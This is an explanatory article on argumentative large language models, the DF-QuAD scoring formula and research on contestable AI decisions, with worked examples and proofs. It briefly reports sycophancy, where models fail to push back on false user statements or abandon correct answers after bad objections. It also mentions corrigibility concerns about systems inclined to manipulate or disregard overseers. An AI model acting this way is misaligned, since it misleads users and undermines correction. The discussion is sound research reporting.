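# Argumentative large language models and contestable AI decisions

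## Contesting a machine's decision, and why arguments might help

An argumentative large language model (ArgLLM) is a system for deciding whether a claim is true. A language model writes arguments for and against the claim and scores them, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a verdict. Researchers at Imperial College London introduced the method in 2024 so that a person who disagrees with the verdict can read the arguments, dispute one and get a different result. The method is part of wider research on contestable AI, which tries to give people a working way to challenge automated decisions.

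*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) includes the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain", adapted from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from language models. Asked directly, a language model answered "false". Asked to reason step by step first, it referred to "available historical records" and again answered "false". The ArgLLM answered "true" with 75% confidence. The paper implies that "true" is correct.

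### Asking the model again

A user who knows that a model's answer is wrong can object in the next message. Freedman and colleagues point out that a language model's output is partly random, so the objection isn't guaranteed to have the effect the user wants, though quite often it does. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in model answers. For instance, they cut the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then revised the answers, once with a user's complaint and once without. The researchers repeated the test on complaints from real conversations.

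| Share of errors fixed in one revision | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (a small open model), planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Another language model did the grading. Its agreement with human checks, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was strong on the planted errors (0.81) but weak on the real conversations (0.24), so the real-conversation rows are rough estimates.

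Older models often failed to correct their mistakes even with good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and models from the Llama family up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong attempt, a second model that had the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. On competition mathematics, even the best models finished 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to the same wrong option. This problem seems to have shrunk since, judging by the Gemini figures above, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

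Models can also fail to push back when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) adds that when models do push back on a false statement, they tend to do so indirectly and with some agreement mixed in, and a study with 300 people suggests that such replies may leave the misconception in place. A model that drops its answer after a sound objection may therefore also drop a correct answer after a bad one. The user sees the answer change but learns little about why, or which part of the earlier reasoning the objection displaced.

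### Contestation and explanation

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a claim is true or false. Freedman and colleagues distinguish claims that stand alone, like the one about Kepler, from claims that come with background information the system must take as true. Their medical claims are of the second kind. The system reads the background to a case and then judges a statement about it. For both kinds, the output is either true or false, which makes experiments easy to score. For decisions with more options, the researchers suggest running the method on each candidate answer.

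Contestation means disputing a decision, or the reasons for it, in a way that can change it. A refused loan applicant contests the refusal by sending the bank new evidence and getting a fresh decision, but not by ticking "I disagree" on a form that nobody reads. Under the similar definition in *Learning to contest argumentative claims* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025), people or other AI systems can challenge an outcome and possibly change it.

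To dispute a system's reasons, a person needs an explanation of why it produced its output. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the decision, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to everyone who has taken a career break. "We refused you because of your career break" is faithful. "We refused you because your income is too low for this sum" may sound more reasonable, but the program doesn't use income. An applicant could send payslips proving that their income is high enough and still be refused.

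*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same connection in general terms, arguing that faithful explanations point a dispute in the right direction and so make a remedy more effective. It also calls for robustness, because two people with nearly identical data should not get drastically different explanations. In practice, a reader can judge whether an explanation is plausible just by reading it, but judging whether it is faithful takes some knowledge of how the system works. Chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes out, has this weakness because nothing forces the final answer to follow from the written steps.

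### Arguments as a graph

Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents information as arguments and the relations between them. Most current work descends from a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung. In Dung's framework, each argument is a node in a graph, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first argument attacks, or counts against, the second. The framework uses only the arrows, not the content of the arguments. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) gives the central idea that an argument is acceptable only if there is a defence against every argument that challenges it.

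Freedman and colleagues give the example of the claim that it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough. One argument against it is that no scientific studies have confirmed the benefit. If that is the only other node in the graph, the claim is rejected, because nothing attacks the objection. Now suppose someone adds a third argument, that a recent trial did find a benefit, and draws an attack arrow from it to the objection. Nothing attacks the new argument, so it is accepted, the objection is rejected, and the claim becomes acceptable again. This makes the formalism attractive for contestation, because adding an argument can reverse the outcome without anyone changing the claim itself.

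Dung's framework does not always settle a dispute. If two arguments attack each other and no other argument affects them, each defends itself, and the basic rule allows a reader to accept either one. The framework also has no way to represent an argument that is in favour of a claim but attacks nothing, such as "Milk is a traditional remedy". Later researchers, including Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex in 2005, added a second kind of arrow, called support, for such arguments.

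If a framework records how arguments are linked but not how strong they are, a weak objection that nobody has answered defeats a claim just as a strong one would. Newer frameworks therefore give each argument a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are considered. A fixed rule then calculates its strength with them included. The claim and its arguments, with their scores and their attack and support links, make up an argument graph, technically called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). "Bipolar" means that the graph has both attack and support links.

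An argument graph of this kind gives a person specific ways to object. Someone who thinks the tradition argument counts for little can lower its score, and someone who knows of a trial can add it. In a chat, either objection would just be more text, with no fixed rule for how the model responds to it.

### The case for argumentation

In a position paper, Leofante and colleagues argue that AI systems should be contestable and that computational argumentation is best suited to making them so. They complain that most AI research produces systems that only give an output, perhaps with an explanation, even though guidelines and some laws call for contestable decisions.

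Leofante and colleagues survey earlier work and find that people might contest a system's design, training data, training procedure, inputs or outputs, or the whole system. In that work the people contesting are always human, but Leofante and colleagues would let other machines contest decisions as well. Some researchers want the person affected to be able to object directly, even without knowing the subject. Others doubt that individuals can manage this alone and propose representatives, or groups acting together as in a class action. A further group has professionals and regulators in mind. The methods proposed in earlier work include involving the people concerned in the design process, outside oversight, and more technical aids such as operation logs and explanations of the model.

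Leofante and colleagues are critical of existing explanation methods, including counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have flipped the decision, for example that an income £3,000 higher would have secured the loan. They object that such an explanation assumes the decision is correct, when the decision may rest on wrong or incomplete data. The explanation is also given only once, with no chance to ask a further question, and it shows none of the steps that led to the result.

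Their example is a lending program with three rules. Anyone who has a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed. Continuously employed applicants get a loan, and everyone else is refused. An applicant who has a job but once took a break is therefore refused. At the simplest level, the applicant can dispute the output, say with evidence that the employer encouraged the break for training. The applicant doesn't strictly need an explanation to do this, but an applicant who knows that the break was the reason knows which evidence to send.

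Disputing the reasoning in a particular case requires a more detailed explanation. If the career break was parental leave, an applicant who can see the rule can object that it penalises people for having children. A list of influential factors that merely includes "career breaks" gives the applicant much less to argue with. A bank manager or regulator may object to the definition of continuous employment itself, without having a particular applicant in mind. This challenges the whole model, so it requires an explanation that covers all cases.

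Contestation also requires what Leofante and colleagues call redress, meaning that the machine must be able to revise how it decides when an objection succeeds. In the lending example, the bank could rewrite the first rule to exempt breaks for training or parental leave, which would alter the result for later applicants too. For a model trained on data, redress may mean further training. This requirement distinguishes contestability from ordinary explainability, which typically does not require anyone to correct the faults that an explanation exposes. It also overlaps with corrigibility, the AI safety problem of building systems that accept correction from their overseers. Leofante and colleagues regard work on corrigibility as narrower because it concentrates on systems whose objectives give them incentives to manipulate or disregard people.

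A contestable system therefore needs explanations and a capacity for redress, the contester needs grounds for the objection, and the system and contester need a way to interact. Research in computational argumentation covers all of these, including methods for extracting explanations from argument graphs, methods for revising the graphs, and formal models of dialogue. Argumentation is also convenient because an objection is itself an argument, so a person's grounds can enter the graph in the same form as the machine's reasons.

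This is a good case that argumentation suits the job, but it doesn't establish the "needs" in the paper's title. Leofante and colleagues leave it to future work to provide evidence by building such systems, expect considerable engineering effort, and accept that other techniques, such as formal verification, could support parts of contestability. The lending example is also an easy one, because its model consists of three readable rules that can be used to explain a decision faithfully, while a large language model has no such rules.

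### The research group and the open question

The ArgLLM was the same group's attempt to get around that obstacle. All six people who wrote the ArgLLM paper also signed the position paper, and both papers come from Imperial's Department of Computing. Francesca Toni, a professor there, formed the department's Computational Logic and Argumentation group, CLArg, in 2010 and is the founding leader of Imperial's Centre for eXplainable AI. Imperial College London's *People* page for the centre also lists Francesco Leofante, an assistant professor. The main funders were the European Research Council, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the bank J.P. Morgan. Brogan's *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible* announced the European grant to Imperial, worth €2.5 million, and the other two funders paid for Toni's research chair. According to Imperial College London's *Current and past projects*,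 the chair ran to September 2025 and the European grant to September 2026.

In the group's solution, the language model supplies only arguments and scores, and the formula computes the verdict from them. Freedman and colleagues compare this to a decision tree, whose rules are a faithful explanation because the tree computes its answer from them. The comparison holds for the step from the graph to the verdict, but not for the step before it, because the arguments and their scores still come from a neural network that nobody can read in the same way.

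A user's challenge to an argument can be understood in two ways. On the hopeful reading, it is real oversight, because the arguments on the screen determine the verdict and a person who spots a bad one can correct it and see the result change. On the sceptical reading, the model has written a plausible rationale, with scores that reflect whatever led it to favour one side, and the user is editing that rationale without correcting the source of the error. The Kepler example fits either reading. The verdict was apparently right, but the argument that decided it, with a score of 85%, begins with the point that Kepler's works were once controversial, which does not establish that they were banned in Spain.

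## How an argumentative language model reaches a verdict

An ArgLLM reaches its verdict in three steps. A language model writes the arguments and then scores them, and a formula computes the claim's final strength. Different models can do the writing and scoring, but Freedman and colleagues used a single model for both in their experiments, with no extra training for the task.

### Writing the arguments

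The writing prompt is for a single short argument that supports or attacks the claim and is relevant to whether the claim is true. The model should write one only if it judges that a valid and convincing argument exists on that side, and should otherwise return "N/A". The wording follows optimisation by prompting, in which a language model searches for prompts that work well. This probably explains why the prompt ends with the instruction to take a deep breath. When a claim comes with background information, a template joins the two into one longer statement, which serves as the claim.

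At depth 1, the model writes one supporter and one attacker, so the graph has three nodes including the claim. At depth 2, the same prompt runs again on each argument as if it were a claim, adding a supporter and an attacker for each and bringing the total to seven nodes. An argument that attacks the attacker helps the claim, so a full depth-2 graph contains three arguments for the claim and three against it.

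Because the model's output is partly random, a second run on the same claim can produce different arguments and even a different verdict. The formula is deterministic, so the same graph always gives the same result.

Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, found a flaw in the prompt for writing arguments. For both supporters and attackers, it told the model to return "N/A" unless there was a non-zero probability that the claim was true. The model could therefore return "N/A" instead of attacking a claim it rated as plainly false, even though such claims should be the easiest to attack strongly. If the missing attacker is left out of the graph, even a weak supporter raises the claim from a starting score of 0.5 to above the threshold, and the verdict is "true". Zhou and colleagues corrected the prompt so that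 an attacker requires a non-zero probability that the claim is false.

### Scoring the arguments

In the second step, the model receives an argument and the statement it supports or attacks. Acting as an analyst, the model rates its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case. Its instructions are to consider how well the argument supports or refutes the statement and whether the argument is correct, accurate and truthful, and to choose a moderate figure when unsure. The percentage, converted to a number from 0 to 1, becomes the base score.

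A single score therefore covers both whether an argument is true and whether it is relevant. In the Kepler example, the point about controversy may well be true and still be weak evidence of a ban. A reader who sees a score of 85% cannot tell how much of it reflects the point's truth and how much reflects its relevance.

The model scores each argument separately. At depth 2, it scores a second-layer argument against the argument directly above it, not against the original claim. The prompt does not include the rival arguments, so only the formula weighs one side against the other.

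Earlier researchers had measured argument quality by comparing arguments in pairs or asking people to rate them. Freedman and colleagues considered this expensive and expected people's ratings of the same argument to vary a lot, so they judged the model's scores indirectly, by checking whether the verdicts were correct. This is practical, but a correct verdict needs only the balance of the scores to be right, so it does not show that an argument scored 0.8 is better than one scored 0.6.

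Zhou and colleagues tested whether more elaborate scoring would help. They tried three methods that take ten samples from the model and measure how closely they agree in meaning, on the theory that a model's answers vary more when it is unsure. Simply asking the model for a number gave the best accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and ArgLLM setting, and was not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. One likely reason is that arguments are long and open-ended, so ten attacks on the same claim may all be good and still make different points, which these methods count as uncertainty. The models were small, and each experiment ran only once.

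To choose their prompts, Freedman and colleagues drafted three for writing and three for scoring, then tested all nine pairs on 400 claims with two models. Results varied widely between models and datasets. The pair they chose had the best average accuracy when the model also scored the claim, but three other pairs did better when the claim started at 0.5. The main experiments may therefore slightly understate the method's accuracy from a neutral start.

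### The claim's own score

The claim is also a node in the graph, so it needs a base score too. Freedman and colleagues used two settings. The neutral claim score is 0.5, so the verdict depends only on the arguments. The estimated claim score is the model's stated confidence that the claim is correct.

The prompt for the estimated score has almost the same wording as the one Freedman and colleagues used for a comparison method that had no arguments and took the model's stated confidence as its answer. In this setting, the ArgLLM starts with the model's unexplained opinion and adjusts it using the arguments.

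### The argument graph in formal terms

Formally, an argument graph is a set of four things:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \langle \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}^-, \mathcal{R}^+, \tau \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of arguments, including the claim. $\mathcal{R}^-$ is the set of attacks, where the pair $(\beta, \alpha)$ means that argument $\beta$ attacks argument $\alpha$. $\mathcal{R}^+$ is the set of supports, written the same way, and no pair can be in both sets. The function $\tau$ (tau) gives every argument $\alpha$ its base score $\tau(\alpha)$, a number from 0 to 1. A gradual semantics is a function $\sigma$ (sigma) that gives every argument its final strength $\sigma(\alpha)$, also from 0 to 1.

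Freedman and colleagues allow only tree-shaped graphs with the claim at the root. Each argument has exactly one path of links to the claim, and no path forms a loop, so the computation can begin with the outermost arguments and work inwards. But a fact that bears on two different arguments has to appear twice, as separate nodes with separate scores, and someone who disputes the fact has to do so in both places.

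### The DF-QuAD formula

The main experiments use a gradual semantics called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. Rago, Toni and colleagues published it in 2016, before large language models, in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*. They developed it for decisions such as those in engineering design, where people with conflicting views have to choose between options. Their example asks whether a building's management system or its occupants should control the ventilation. Two arguments favour the management system: it saves energy, and elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three objections attack the argument about elderly occupants. Occupant control has one argument for it and one against. If every option and argument starts with a score of 0.5, the management system ends with about 0.77 and occupant control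 with 0.5.

DF-QuAD first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, and all its supporters into another. If the attackers have final strengths $v_1, \dots, v_n$, their combined strength is

$$v_a = 1 - (1 - v_1)(1 - v_2)\cdots(1 - v_n)$$

The combined strength of the supporters, $v_s$, comes from the same formula. Each combined strength is 0 if there are no arguments on that side. If there is only one attacker, the combined strength equals that attacker's strength, while two attackers at 0.6 and 0.5 combine to $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Further attackers bring the total closer to 1 but never above it.

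The next formula moves the argument away from its base score, written $v_0$, according to the gap between the two sides:

$$\sigma(\alpha) = \begin{cases} v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a \ge v_s \\ v_0 + (1 - v_0)\,(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a \end{cases}$$

An argument's score moves from its base score toward 0 if the attack is stronger than the support, and toward 1 if the support is stronger. The fraction of the distance it moves equals the difference between the two strengths. The base score stays unchanged if the strengths are equal or the argument has no attackers or supporters.

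DF-QuAD is called "discontinuity-free" because it avoids the sudden jumps in strength that an older formula allowed. Under that formula, an argument with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, and adding one very weak supporter could raise it to a fairly high value. Under DF-QuAD, a new supporter of strength 0.01 changes the gap between the two sides by at most 0.01, so the result also moves by at most 0.01. Other gradual semantics offer different guarantees about what happens when a person edits the graph.

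### A worked example

This example again uses the claim that it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough, with a neutral claim score and a depth-2 graph. The scores and most of the arguments are invented for illustration.

| Argument | Link | Base score | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk is a traditional remedy | Supports the claim | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Many traditional remedies do not work | Attacks "traditional remedy" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
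| Many families still use it | Supports "traditional remedy" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No scientific studies have confirmed the benefit | Attacks the claim | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Doctors rarely suggest milk for a cough | Supports "no studies" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Few researchers have looked into it | Attacks "no studies" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **The claim** | | 0.5 | 0.36 |

The four outer arguments have nothing attached to them, so they keep their base scores. The argument about traditional remedies faces an attack of 0.6 and has support of 0.2. Attack leads by 0.4, so the argument loses 40% of its base score:

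$$0.8 - 0.8 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = 0.48$$

The argument about missing studies has support of 0.5 against an attack of 0.3. Support leads by 0.2, so the argument gains 20% of its distance to 1:

$$0.7 + (1 - 0.7) \times (0.5 - 0.3) = 0.76$$

The claim now has support of 0.48 and an attack of 0.76:

$$0.5 - 0.5 \times (0.76 - 0.48) = 0.36$$

An ArgLLM returns "true" if the claim's final strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise, so this claim is false.

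The second layer decided the outcome by adding an attack that weakened the remedy argument. At depth 1, the remedy argument would have supported the claim with a strength of 0.8 against its rival's attack of 0.7, so the claim would have scored 0.55 and been judged true.

### How much the arguments decide

Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, prove that for a base score of 0.5 the two cases of the formula reduce to one:

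$$\sigma(\alpha) = 0.5 + 0.5\,(v_s - v_a)$$

With a neutral claim score, the ArgLLM judges the claim true exactly when its combined support exceeds its combined attack. At depth 1, the ArgLLM compares two numbers from the language model and picks the side with the higher one. A tie gives a score of 0.5, which counts as false.

An estimated claim score favors one side before the arguments are counted. A claim that starts at 0.6 is judged false if attack exceeds support by about 0.17 or more, but a claim that starts at 0.9 is judged false only if the gap is about 0.44 or more. In the cough example, the gap is 0.28. If the model had initially been 80% confident in the claim, the same six arguments would have lowered the score to 0.58, and the verdict would have been "true". Any starting score above about 0.69 would have led to the same verdict.

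In the Kepler example, the supporting argument scored 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. Under DF-QuAD, those scores would raise a claim that started at a neutral 0.5 only to 0.575, yet Freedman and colleagues report a final strength of 0.75, which requires a starting score of about 0.71. If the claim did start there, it would have come out true without any arguments, even though the supporting argument seemed to decide the case. The two arguments together would have raised the claim's strength only slightly. A user could still have overturned the verdict by disputing the supporting argument, since cutting its score to zero would have lowered the claim's strength to about 0.21.

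Freedman and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 because it suited the task, and they did not tune it. A single threshold forces a verdict even when the arguments are almost evenly balanced. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two thresholds. Its system returns "false" if the final strength is one third or below, "true" if it is two thirds or above, and "uncertain" in between, so 0.36 would count as uncertain. The system keeps DF-QuAD and the neutral claim score. It uses only one layer of arguments but allows any number on each side.

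The 2026 system also trains the language model. DF-QuAD is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in each base score would alter the claim's final strength. The researchers compared the final strength with the correct answer (1 for true, 0 for false and 0.5 for uncertain) and adjusted the scoring model to shrink the difference. They also trained the writing model by reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards to arguments that led to the correct verdict.

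Training a model on verdicts alone can make its scores reflect the quality of arguments less accurately. One test measured how well the scores matched an expected ranking of arguments from better to worse, where 1 is perfect agreement. Before this training, Qwen3-8B reached 0.88. Afterward, agreement fell to 0.71 in one version and 0.53 in another, even though the first version's verdicts had improved. Additional training on ranking arguments and giving paraphrases consistent scores raised both versions above 0.9. A developer who wants users to dispute individual scores therefore has reason to train the scores as well as the verdicts.

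### The difference from chain of thought

Freedman and colleagues compared the ArgLLM with chain of thought, which they ran in two prompts. They first asked the model to think step by step about whether the claim was correct. They then gave the reasoning back to the model in a fresh context and asked it to complete a sentence with "true" or "false".

| Step | ArgLLM | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
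| Write the reasons | Language model | Language model |
| Score each reason | Language model | No separate step |
| Set the claim's starting score | Fixed at 0.5, or language model | No separate step |
| Weigh the reasons against each other | DF-QuAD formula | Language model |
| Give the verdict | Fixed threshold | Language model |

An ArgLLM's verdict cannot conflict with its graph, whereas a chain-of-thought answer can conflict with the written reasons. Anyone with the scores and links can recompute the verdict by hand, as in the cough example, and see how a different score would change it. This guarantee covers only the last two rows of the table. In the rows above, the ArgLLM relies on a language model more often than chain of thought does. A depth-2 graph with an estimated claim score takes thirteen prompts (six to write the arguments, six to score them and one to score the claim), compared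 with two for chain of thought.

The formula also can't account for repetition between arguments, because its only inputs are their scores and the links between them. If two attackers make the same point in different words and each has a strength of 0.6, DF-QuAD combines them to 0.84, just as it would for two independent objections. A language model that read both might detect the repetition. The experiments by Freedman and colleagues largely avoid this problem because each argument has only one attacker and one supporter, but it becomes more serious in wider graphs.

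### ArgLLM-App

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turned the method into a public web application. The user types in a claim or another question with two possible answers, and the application displays the argument graph next to a chat window. The paper's example, "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", shows that the method can also be applied to forecasts. The application works only with OpenAI's models, and the user can choose DF-QuAD or one of two other gradual semantics.

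Users also choose the size of the graph. The application generates one or two layers, with up to four attackers and four supporters for each argument. Dejl and colleagues stop at two layers to avoid overloading users, although a user can add a third by hand. At the widest setting, a two-layer graph still has 73 nodes, because the claim has eight arguments and each of those has eight more. A user who wants a graph that is quick to check therefore has to limit the number of attackers and supporters as well as the number of layers.

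The most direct way to dispute the result is to move a slider that sets an argument's base score. The formula then recomputes the claim's final strength without needing a language model. Users can also press a button to add an argument that supports or attacks any existing one. Because the formula doesn't account for the content of arguments, an objection that is already in the graph counts twice if a user adds it again.

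Users can upload PDFs they trust. The application converts each one to plain text with simple formatting and adds it to the model's prompts, so that the arguments can draw on it. The language model still selects and phrases the material, and the formula cannot check an argument against its source. Users therefore have to read the relevant passage to find out whether an argument reflects the document.

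In the chat window, a user can provide information in ordinary language, which the application can turn into new arguments. The system must then classify each remark as support or attack and select the claim or argument it applies to. For example, if a user writes that accession talks usually take more than ten years, the system could attach this to the claim itself or to an argument about Ukraine's timetable, and the effect on the final strength would differ. Chatting is easier than editing a graph, but it means a language model interprets the user's objection before the formula is applied. The new argument appears in the graph, so a user who checks it can spot a misreading and cancel its effect by moving its slider to zero.

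## What the proofs guarantee when a user disputes an argument

Disputing an argument is useful only if the verdict changes in the direction the user expects. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD the claim's strength never moves in the opposite direction. They define two properties, one for changing an argument's score and one for adding an argument, and show that DF-QuAD satisfies both.

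### The two contestability properties

Both properties depend on whether an argument is for or against the claim, which a reader can work out by counting the attack links on its path to the claim. The argument is for the claim if the count is even, including zero, and against it if the count is odd. In the cough example, "Few researchers have looked into it" attacks the argument about missing studies, which attacks the claim. Its path has two attack links, so it is for the claim.

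The first property, base score contestability, concerns a change to one score. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be an argument graph for the claim $\alpha^*$, and let $\mathcal{Q}'$ be the same graph with a higher base score for one argument $\beta$. Then

$$\sigma_{\mathcal{Q}}(\alpha^*) \le \sigma_{\mathcal{Q}'}(\alpha^*) \quad \text{if } \beta \text{ is for the claim,}$$

$$\sigma_{\mathcal{Q}}(\alpha^*) \ge \sigma_{\mathcal{Q}'}(\alpha^*) \quad \text{if } \beta \text{ is against it.}$$

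The first property means that raising the score of an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's score, and raising the score of an argument against it never raises the claim's score. The second property, argument relation contestability, has the same two inequalities, but here $\mathcal{Q}'$ is the old graph plus a new argument $\beta$ linked to an existing argument. Lowering a score or deleting an outermost argument reverses one of these steps, so the properties cover those edits too.

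### Why DF-QuAD has both properties

The proof starts with single links between arguments. DF-QuAD combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and, separately, those of its supporters. Neither combined strength can fall when one of those attackers or supporters gets stronger. The formula then lowers the argument's strength as the combined attack grows and raises it as the combined support grows. Making a supporter stronger therefore never weakens the argument, and making an attacker stronger never strengthens it.

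Raising an argument's base score makes that argument stronger or leaves its strength unchanged. Along its path to the claim, each support link passes on any change in the same direction, and each attack link reverses it. The claim's strength therefore cannot fall if the path has an even number of attack links, and cannot rise if the number is odd.

The second property follows from the first. A new argument has nothing attached to it, so its final strength equals its base score. If that score is 0, the argument multiplies the product in the formula for combined strength by $1 - 0 = 1$ and changes nothing. Adding an argument at 0.6 therefore has the same effect as adding it at 0 and then raising its base score to 0.6, and the first property applies to that increase.

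This step assumes that setting an argument's base score to 0 has the same effect as removing it, which isn't true of every formula. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) presents a system for disputing AI-written descriptions of data. In that system, an argument with no links ends with a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, depending on its base score, so a user who sets the base score to 0 doesn't eliminate the argument's influence.

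The proof also relies on the graph being a tree. Suppose one fact supports the claim directly and also supports two objections to it, each with a base score of 0, and the claim's score starts at 0.5. If the fact's score rises from 0 to 0.5, the claim's score falls to 0.375. If the fact's score then rises to 1, the claim's score returns to 0.5. Raising the fact's score can therefore either lower or raise the claim's score, so no rule about the direction of the effect can hold. Freedman and colleagues require tree-shaped graphs, which rules out such cases.

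### Contesting the cough verdict

In the cough example, the claim ended at 0.36 and the verdict was "false". Suppose a user thinks that "Many traditional remedies do not work" is a poor reason to doubt this particular remedy, and cuts its score from 0.6 to 0.1. The remedy argument now has support of 0.2 against an attack of 0.1, so it gains 10% of its distance to 1:

$$0.8 + (1 - 0.8) \times (0.2 - 0.1) = 0.82$$

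The argument about missing studies still has a strength of 0.76, so the claim becomes

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.82 - 0.76) = 0.53$$

and the verdict turns to "true". A cut to just under 0.25 would have been enough.

The next table shows the same calculation for every argument in the graph. Sensitivity is the rate at which the claim's strength changes as the argument's base score starts to rise.

| Argument | Base score | Sensitivity | Claim's strength without the argument | Base score that makes the verdict "true" |
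|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk is a traditional remedy | 0.8 | +0.30 | 0.120 | None |
| Many traditional remedies do not work | 0.6 | −0.40 | 0.540 | Below 0.25 |
| Many families still use it | 0.2 | +0.40 | 0.280 | Above 0.55 |
| No scientific studies have confirmed the benefit | 0.7 | −0.40 | 0.740 | Below 0.35 |
| Doctors rarely suggest milk for a cough | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.495 | None |
| Few researchers have looked into it | 0.3 | +0.15 | 0.315 | Above about 0.81 |

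For two of the six arguments, a successful dispute raises the claim's score, as the proof requires, but cannot change the verdict on its own. Raising the remedy argument's score to 1 brings the claim only to 0.42, because the attack on that argument still removes 40% of its score. Deleting the argument about doctors brings the claim to 0.495, just short of the score needed to change the verdict.

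The position of a new argument also affects the verdict. Suppose the user knows of a recent trial that found a benefit. To reverse the verdict, the trial needs a score above about 0.73 if it attacks the argument about missing studies, but only about 0.54 if it directly supports the claim. A system that turns a user's chat message into an argument, as ArgLLM-App does, can therefore decide the outcome by where it attaches the message.

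Freedman and colleagues illustrate contestation with a claim from StrategyClaim, their set of claims that take several steps of reasoning to check. The model Mixtral gave the attacking argument a score of 0.9, and the ArgLLM wrongly returned "false". The argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 produced the correct answer, "true". In a second example, a user adds a supporting argument and the verdict changes from "false" to "true". Both examples show that the mechanism works, but people who already knew the right answer constructed them, so they don't show how often a user would spot the fallacy or choose a low enough score.

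### How strong an objection must be

When the claim starts at the model's own confidence, the objection also has to overcome that starting score. Suppose the claim starts at $v$, above 0.5, and the attackers' combined strength exceeds the supporters' by $g$. DF-QuAD gives the claim a final strength of $v(1 - g)$. The verdict is "false" when this is 0.5 or less, which means

$$g \ge 1 - \frac{1}{2v}$$

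For a claim that starts at 0.9, this formula gives the earlier gap of about 0.44. Even a claim that starts at 1 is rejected if attack exceeds support by 0.5, so a claim can be overturned whatever its starting score. For a claim that starts below 0.5, the rule is reversed, and support must exceed attack by more than $1 - 1/(2(1 - v))$.

However, strong enough support can prevent new attacks on a claim from changing its verdict. Combined attack never exceeds 1, so if a claim starts at $v$ and its supporters have a combined strength of $v_s$, its score cannot fall below $v \times v_s$. For a claim that starts at 0.9, combined support above about 0.56 keeps this minimum above 0.5, so no number of new attackers on the claim can make the verdict "false".

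The Kepler claim is such a case, with a starting score of about 0.71 and a supporting argument scored at 0.85. Adding one perfect objection to the claim, or even twenty, would lower its score only to about 0.60. To overturn the verdict, the user would have to weaken the supporting argument by lowering its score or attacking it. A user couldn't learn this from the two properties, which guarantee only that a new objection won't raise the claim's score.

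### When the formula does not respond

Under DF-QuAD, an edit can also have no effect. If one attacker has a strength of 1, the combined attack is already 1, and changing the other attackers makes no difference. The prompt for scoring arguments allows an answer of 100%, so this can happen in practice. Freedman and colleagues write in their introduction that modifying the graph "will have a measurable effect on the output", which is more than they prove for DF-QuAD, because their inequalities allow the claim's strength to stay the same.

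*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A claim with a base score of 1 has one attacker of strength 1, and DF-QuAD reduces the claim to 0. Adding a second attacker and one supporter, each also of strength 1, returns the claim to 1, because combined attack and combined support are then both 1 and cancel. The claim regains its full base score even though it has two attackers and only one supporter.

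An alternative is the quadratic energy semantics, which Nico Potyka published in 2018. It adds up strengths instead of multiplying. The energy of an argument is the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers:

$$E_\alpha = \sum_{\text{supporters } \beta} \sigma(\beta) \; - \sum_{\text{attackers } \gamma} \sigma(\gamma)$$

A second function turns positive energy into a number between 0 and 1, and the argument moves that fraction of the way towards 1 or 0:

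$$h(x) = \frac{\max(x, 0)^2}{1 + \max(x, 0)^2}, \qquad \sigma(\alpha) = \tau(\alpha) + (1 - \tau(\alpha))\,h(E_\alpha) - \tau(\alpha)\,h(-E_\alpha)$$

A claim with a base score of 1 and one attacker of strength 1 has $E = -1$ and a final strength of 0.5. A second such attacker lowers it to 0.2. Because the sum is unbounded, enough attackers can push any claim's strength as close to 0 as the user likes, including that of the Kepler claim. Alfano and colleagues call this ability to approach either extreme "open-mindedness" and list it among the principles that quadratic energy satisfies and DF-QuAD does not.

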